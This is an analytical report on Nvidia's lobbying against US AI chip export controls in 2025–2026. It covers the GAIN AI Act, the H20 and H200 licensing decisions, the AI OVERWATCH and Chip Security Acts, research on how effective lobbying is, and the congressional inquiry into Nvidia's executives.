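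Neither the amendment nor Nvidia's statements gave delivery times or order numbers. Nvidia was probably right about the H20s it had already made. It had written off billions of dollars of them, and selling finished stock takes no factory capacity. But new H20s might compete with Blackwell chips for the same factories. A test that counted only H20 orders would miss that conflict, because an American company waiting for a Blackwell chip doesn't want an H20. The November bill dealt with this by counting American orders for comparable chips that use a substantially similar production process or supply.

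Banks asked why Nvidia would oppose the bill if it had no backlog. "Their opposition makes me very suspicious," he said in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*. But Nvidia had reasons to object even if it had no backlog. It would have had to certify a forecast of the next year's production, with penalties for misrepresentation. A large American buyer could also have held up a Chinese sale by placing an order, although the bill required the Commerce Department to write rules for orders made in bad faith. And if the bill's supporters were right about the shortage, Nvidia could rarely have signed the certification, which would have made the bill close to a ban.

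### Who lobbied on each side

Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons joined Banks and Warren in sponsoring the November version of the bill. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) also lists Republican Roger Wicker and Democrat Jack Reed as backers.

Nvidia's customers Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Microsoft had sided with Nvidia against the diffusion rule, but its two positions were consistent. The diffusion rule would have limited where Microsoft could build data centres, while the GAIN AI Act would have put it ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips. The November exemption for cloud companies gave Microsoft another reason to support the bill.

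Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, reported lobbying on the bill in the third quarter of 2025, according to a filing cited by Axios. The filing doesn't show whether Anthropic supported the bill, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In February 2026 he met Warren on the day she announced plans with Banks for another bill against chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

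The Semiconductor Industry Association sided with Nvidia and asked the leaders of both chambers to remove Banks's language from the defence bill, according to Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights 'America First' export control proposal*. Sacks also urged Senate Republicans to drop it. The administration worried that the language would undercut a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). By November, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

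This put Republican supporters in an awkward position, and they avoided criticising the president. A spokesperson for Banks told Axios that the senator "trusts the president's judgment" (*Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*, 2025). In the same article, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill as a way for Congress to regain some control over exports without opposing Trump's H20 policy.

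### The bills in Nvidia's filings

The issue descriptions in Nvidia's lobbying reports show only part of this fight. The trade entry for the last quarter of 2025, as Quiver Quantitative reproduces it, names the defence bill and Senate amendment 3505, but not the GAIN AI Act. Banks and Warren's September amendment was a different one, number 3714.

Nvidia's early 2026 report was more specific and listed three chip bills. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Cotton sponsored it in the Senate. The original text (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location-verification technology in covered chips. A June 2026 version (House Rules Committee, 2026) allows a year and calls for a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has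 illegally diverted a chip, which gives chipmakers more choice of method. AMD also lobbied on the bill in 2025.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use of restricted chips. At present, a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on the same chip in a data centre elsewhere.

The AI OVERWATCH Act threatened Nvidia's sales in China. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in the House. Banks introduced a version in the Senate in spring 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). As Khawam describes the January 2026 text, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing chips such as the H200 for China, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The president could veto that resolution. The same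 procedure has applied to arms sales since 1976, and none of about 300 attempts to use it has stopped a sale.

Other parts of the bill would be more restrictive. The department would have to refuse licences for chips more powerful than the H200, including Nvidia's top Blackwell processors. It would also have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that met the processing thresholds for the H200's tier, which would limit Nvidia's practice of designing products just under the top limit. Existing licences for covered chips would end. The H20's processing power probably falls below the bill's thresholds, but the bill might still cover it because of its memory bandwidth.

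### "Doomers" and "paid minions"

In public, Nvidia tried to link export limits to people who fear an AI catastrophe, whom critics call "doomers". In September 2025 it told Tom's Hardware that the diffusion rule had been "based on doomer science fiction" and should not return. It accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" of trying to overturn Trump's AI plan. Some AI safety groups did support the GAIN AI Act, so the label suited part of the coalition, but it described the bill itself poorly, since the text is about American buyers and foreign adversaries and requires nothing to prevent AI from escaping human control.

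Republican sponsors answered Nvidia in Trump's own terms. Banks called the bill "simply an American first amendment" on former Trump strategist Steve Bannon's podcast, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Cotton, the third-ranking Senate Republican, endorsed the bill within days of Nvidia's statement.

The argument became nastier in January 2026, shortly before Mast's committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act. Over two days, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, posted very similar attacks on the bill. Two made the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Several called the Republican bill a Democratic scheme. The publication Model Republic found that some of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before, but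 did not identify who paid for this one. Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Mast blamed the company anyway, writing to Huang that "you and your paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. The copied wording is good evidence of coordination, but Mast offered no proof that Nvidia was behind it.

In a July 2026 interview with Axios, Huang was still warning Washington against "science fiction" fears about AI (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). A month later, the right-leaning groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action asked House leaders to keep the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, in the next defence bill. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the White House and the technology industry opposed all three acts.

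## Did the lobbying change policy?

Apart from the H20 licence requirement in April, the main export decisions of 2025 favoured Nvidia. But most of the company's reported lobbying spending came after the first two favourable decisions, so it is a poor explanation for them.

| Date in 2025 | Decision | Nvidia's reported lobbying around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 9 | US government requires a licence for H20 sales to China | $940,000 in the quarter that had just ended |
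| May 13 | BIS announces the end of the diffusion rule | $620,000 in the whole second quarter |
| July 14 | Nvidia says the government will license H20 sales again | The same $620,000, plus two weeks of the third quarter |
| August 11 | Trump confirms that the government will take 15 percent of H20 revenue from China | Vogel Group registered six days earlier, BGR three days later |
| December 3 | Bloomberg reports that the defence bill omits the GAIN AI Act | $1.9 million in the third quarter and most of the fourth quarter's $1.46 million |
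| December 8 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales to China | As above |

### What happened before each decision

Nvidia failed to prevent restrictions on its H20 chip in April, despite having both lobbyists and access to the president. NPR reported on April 9 that the White House had shelved the restriction after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. That same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip. On April 14 the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia announced the same day that it and its partners would build up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years.

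BIS dropped the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply with it. The agency said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day with executives including Huang, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 Blackwell chips to the Saudi company Humain.

Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, four days before Nvidia announced the H20 reversal. They met again in early August, and the Commerce Department then began issuing licences. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15. AMD accepted the same terms for its own China chip. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect when Nvidia reported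 results in late August.

Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill in the final talks. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the decision on December 3, the day Huang visited the Capitol and was seen outside the House speaker's office. Negotiators had probably made the decision before he arrived. Five days later, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25 percent cut. BIS began reviewing those sales case by case in January 2026.

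### The timing test

Nvidia originally reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, about 31 percent of the year's total. It spent the least in the quarter when the diffusion rule ended. The third-quarter peak in spending and the August hires came too late to affect that decision or the H20 reversal. The two new firms also reported contacting only Congress, which made neither decision.

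This rules out the simplest explanation, that Nvidia multiplied its lobbying budget and the administration then gave way, but it doesn't show that lobbying had no effect in the spring. Nvidia listed the diffusion rule in its first-quarter report, and arguments made in March could have influenced a decision in May. Persuading a few senior officials may also cost very little, since the cost of a month of phone calls from Teter would be tiny compared with a single outside firm's fees.

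Nvidia's lobbying spending fits much better with Congress's decision in December to drop the amendment from Banks and Warren. The spending tripled in the quarter when they filed it. But a company spends more on lobbying when it is under threat, so Nvidia's spending would have risen just as much if the lobbying had no effect.

Banks has since overstated how much Nvidia spent fighting his bill. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The $5 million was Nvidia's lobbying total for all issues in 2025. Nvidia spent nearly a third of it before Banks filed the amendment, so it could have spent at most about $3.4 million on his bill.

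### Trump, Sacks and the trade talks

The diffusion rule probably had little chance under Trump whatever Nvidia did. He had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI within days of taking office. Nvidia was one of many opponents of the rule, including Microsoft, Oracle and governments that faced quotas. The administration was also negotiating chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that would have been hard to fit under the rule's caps. It had to decide what to do with the rule before the May 15 compliance deadline.

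Officials gave two explanations for allowing the H20 sales. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had included the chip in a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a bargaining chip in the talks. Sacks defended the sales with Nvidia's own argument about Huawei. The trade explanation is plausible because China had restricted magnet exports that spring and could offer to ease the restrictions. It also fits the H200 decision, which followed the October 30 trade truce between Trump and Xi Jinping. But it can't explain why the administration ended the diffusion rule, since doing so left the ban on selling top chips to China in place.

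Sacks's views cannot be fully separated from Nvidia's influence. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that he and Huang had become allies that spring and that Huang then made the case to Trump in the Oval Office. Sacks had favoured light regulation long before, so Nvidia did not need to persuade him of that. The company may still have supplied him with arguments and figures, but no public record shows how much of his position came from Nvidia.

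Huang's access is the best-documented of the rival explanations, because he has now described it under oath. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told House investigators on December 1, 2026, that Trump and Lutnick were his two main contacts in the administration. He said he spoke to Trump a handful of times over a year, generally by phone, and met Lutnick about as often. Other Nvidia employees usually attended the in-person meetings, but he generally took the president's calls alone. He also said he routinely removes messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any he exchanged with either man, which leaves few records to check his account against.

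A few conversations could matter a great deal when one person makes the decision, as Trump's story of haggling over the percentage suggests. But access to Trump did not prevent the April restriction or later get Nvidia everything it wanted. Transport Topics reported that Trump had floated sales of a weaker version of Blackwell, but that key Cabinet members opposed them. He allowed sales of the older H200 instead.

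The effect of Nvidia's donations on policy is harder to judge. Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and $25 million towards his White House ballroom. The ballroom gift was five times what the company reported spending on lobbying in 2025, but its size does not show that Nvidia received anything for it. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money. He said he did not know who made the request, but that it was not Trump. Nvidia was not on the list of 37 ballroom donors that the White House released in October 2025, and the gift became known through Huang's remarks and press reports.

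### Which of these contacts the filings capture

| Contact or payment | What Nvidia's quarterly lobbying report would show |
|---|---|
| Registered lobbyists meeting officials or congressional staff | The issue and the agency or chamber, without dates or officials' names |
| Huang's talks with Trump and Lutnick | A share of his pay and travel costs within the total, without his name |
| Teter's talks with political appointees at Commerce | The same, as long as Nvidia does not list him as a lobbyist |
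| Inaugural and ballroom gifts | Nothing. A separate half-yearly form covers inaugural gifts and some payments to bodies that officials control |
| Pledges to invest in the United States | Nothing |

Teter's testimony describes dealings with officials that the reports don't cover. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, sent Teter draft national security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed the draft to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with several US agencies.

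The committee's Republican majority gave that account under a headline about "Chinese Military Companies", and did not say whether BIS accepted any of the edits. Agencies also have good reason to ask a seller whether its customers could meet a proposed condition. Still, Nvidia had a part in writing the terms of its own licences, which is a more direct role in policy than most lobbying achieves. Kessler is a political appointee, so the call may count as a lobbying contact. But the LDA exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, which might cover the edits.

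### What research finds about lobbying money

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, found little connection between money and winning in Washington lobbying. The study followed a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on for four years and drew on interviews with 315 lobbyists and officials. Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues. Where two sides opposed each other, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 50 percent. The side with more high-level allies in government won 78 percent of the time, although that comparison was possible on fewer issues.

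Nvidia won the fight over the GAIN AI Act, although two of the bill's supporters reported far more lobbying. Microsoft and Amazon together reported spending $6.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, more than three times Nvidia's figure. Those totals cover many other subjects, however, and Nvidia had the support of the Semiconductor Industry Association and the White House.

Lobbying can be worthwhile even if spending correlates only weakly with winning. The correlation may understate lobbying's influence because rich companies have often already shaped existing policy, and big spending by one side tends to draw in the other. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) addresses part of this problem by modelling how much companies on each side of federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress would choose to spend, given what they stood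 to gain or lose. Kang found that lobbying had a very small effect on a policy's chance of enactment, but the average return was above 130 percent because the companies had so much at stake.

The same arithmetic applies to Nvidia, which expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in a single quarter. If half of that was profit, $5 million of lobbying would pay for itself by raising the chance of recovering one such quarter's revenue by 0.125 percentage points. No one could detect an effect that small in a record of six decisions. The budget is therefore evidence of how much Nvidia had at stake, but it is little evidence of how much the lobbying influenced policy.

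Most of this research concerns Congress, whereas the administration made most of the decisions that Nvidia cared about. Veljko Fotak and colleagues studied a closer case in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024), which examined about 7,000 requests by listed companies for exemptions from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved roughly 15 percent. Companies that had given more to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, and those that had given more to Democrats were less likely. An increase of one standard deviation in Republican donations was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the approval rate. Export licences involve similar discretion, but researchers could compare thousands of tariff requests, and there was only one H20 decision.

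### Is it easier to block a bill than to change a rule?

Opponents of a proposal have the advantage in Congress because a committee chair, a party leader, either chamber or the president can stop a bill. In *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), Amy McKay reanalysed interviews with 776 lobbyists about 77 policy proposals from around 1980, and estimated that it took about 3.5 lobbyists in favour of a proposal to offset one against.

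The executive branch can change its own export rules without a vote in Congress. The administration restricted the H20 in April and reversed itself in July without publishing a new threshold. Anyone who could persuade the president could easily get the rule changed, and the change could be undone just as easily. Nvidia therefore needed little conventional lobbying to win the H20 reversal. It had more use for lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, because dozens of legislators and their staff had a say in the bill. Nvidia's spending and hiring are consistent with that difference.

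The annual defence bill can also help supporters of export controls. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and the president must accept any measure negotiators agree to include or veto the entire bill. In July 2026, Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that by September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions.

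Nvidia appears to be losing the fight over chip export controls. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the defense bill. The package would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed it.

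Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the bill because it includes military spending the president wants, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

The GAIN AI Act had also passed the Senate before negotiators removed it, so the final negotiations decided the outcome in both years. Nvidia's reported quarterly lobbying spending was only slightly lower in the first half of 2026 than at the end of 2025, so something other than the budget must explain most of the difference between the two outcomes. By December 2026, Nvidia's relations with Congress had become much worse.

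### Beijing's refusals and the congressional inquiry

Nvidia's wins in Washington brought in less money than it had hoped. After Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began. A 15 percent share of those later sales would have given the government at most $7.5 million.

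The H200 did somewhat better, at least in getting export approval. The Commerce Department approved shipments of thousands of the chips to companies that the Pentagon alleges the Chinese military backs, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, though Faisal notes that it made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

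The inquiry began in November 2026, after reports about Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, and American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled some of them to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, said he wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence had influenced Huang's views and, through him, US policy (Mollenkamp 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Huang denied under oath that Chinese officials or the former executive had asked him to lobby for chip sales. He had publicly opposed the controls for years before the inquiry, and Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to explain his opposition.

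The House Foreign Affairs and China committees questioned Huang on December 1 and Teter on December 2. By the chairmen's count, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026)). According to lawmakers, Huang said Teter was responsible for export compliance, and Teter said it wasn't really him. AFP says Teter oversees Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance work (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026)). If so, Teter was responsible for Nvidia's compliance with export controls while pressing officials to loosen them.

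Teter also testified that in 2025 he asked BIS enforcement officials about their Megaspeed investigation, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They replied that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual". The LDA exempts communications with an agency about its own investigations, so even a complete set of lobbying reports would have omitted his inquiry.

None of this is a finding against Nvidia. Huang told senators on December 3 that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that the company has complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*), and a department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the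 company. CBS News has separately alleged that Lutnick and a senior Commerce official repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick calls that report "fake news" and is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.
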